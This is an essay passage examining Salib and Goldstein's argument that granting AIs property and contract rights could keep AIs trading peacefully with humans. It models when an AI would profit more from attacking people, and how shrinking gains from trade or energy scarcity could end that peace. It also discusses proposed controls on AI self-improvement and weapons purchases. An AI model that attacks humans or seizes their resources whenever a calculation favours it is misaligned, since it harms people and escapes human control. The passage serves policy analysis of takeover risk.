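Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side still does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Suppose trade is worth 5,001 to an AI, just over the threshold. The AI should trade only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that humans will too. If trade is worth 22,400, a 5.4 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs the rights early, while they are still weak, would help convince them that humans intend to cooperate.

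They also cite evidence from human conflicts. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. There has also been less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded with each other. This is reasonable evidence that trade can restrain groups that need each other, but neither group could manufacture a substitute for the other.

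### When the gains from trade shrink

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing left to offer. If people traded only resources, AIs would have a reason for peace only until they had acquired those resources, so human work has to stay valuable. They think it could, even if AIs become better than people at every task, because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant is slower.

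An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for work it values more. But if it were short of energy, people would be competing with it for what it needed most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would then prefer to do the work itself and take the energy people use.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, either. Tractors and trucks reduced the value of horses' work below the cost of their feed and stabling, even though horses could pull as well as before. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. People are better protected than horses because they own property and make the laws, but that protection comes from their power rather than the value of their work.

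A gradual decline in the gains from trade could be enough to end peace between AIs and humans. Suppose an AI that doesn't discount the future trades with humans once a day, gaining 3 from each trade at first, while an attack would always be worth 5,000 to it. If the gain per trade shrinks by 30 percent a year, all future trade is worth only about 3,100. If it shrinks by 10 percent a year, future trade is worth about 10,400 at first but falls below 5,000 after seven years. More patience can't make up for the loss in either case.

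Both sides would still have a reason for peace, because war destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each would get 40 percent on average by fighting. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 percent. This reason for peace weakens as one side becomes more likely to win and can win with less destruction.

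AIs could also influence how fast the gains shrink. An AI that owned property could invest in machines that do what people do for it, just as the contractor did, without attacking anyone. Salib and Goldstein suggest a law forbidding AIs from getting better at tasks where people still have an absolute advantage. They also propose requiring human oversight when AIs improve their own abilities, barring AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and making them report how they use computing power. AIs with property and contracts would have something to lose if they broke these rules.

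In the warehouse, a rule like the first would stop the system from buying the machines, whatever its discount rate. The rule would also raise the price of shipping a parcel, and people would have to keep enforcing it for as long as the machines were cheaper than the crew.
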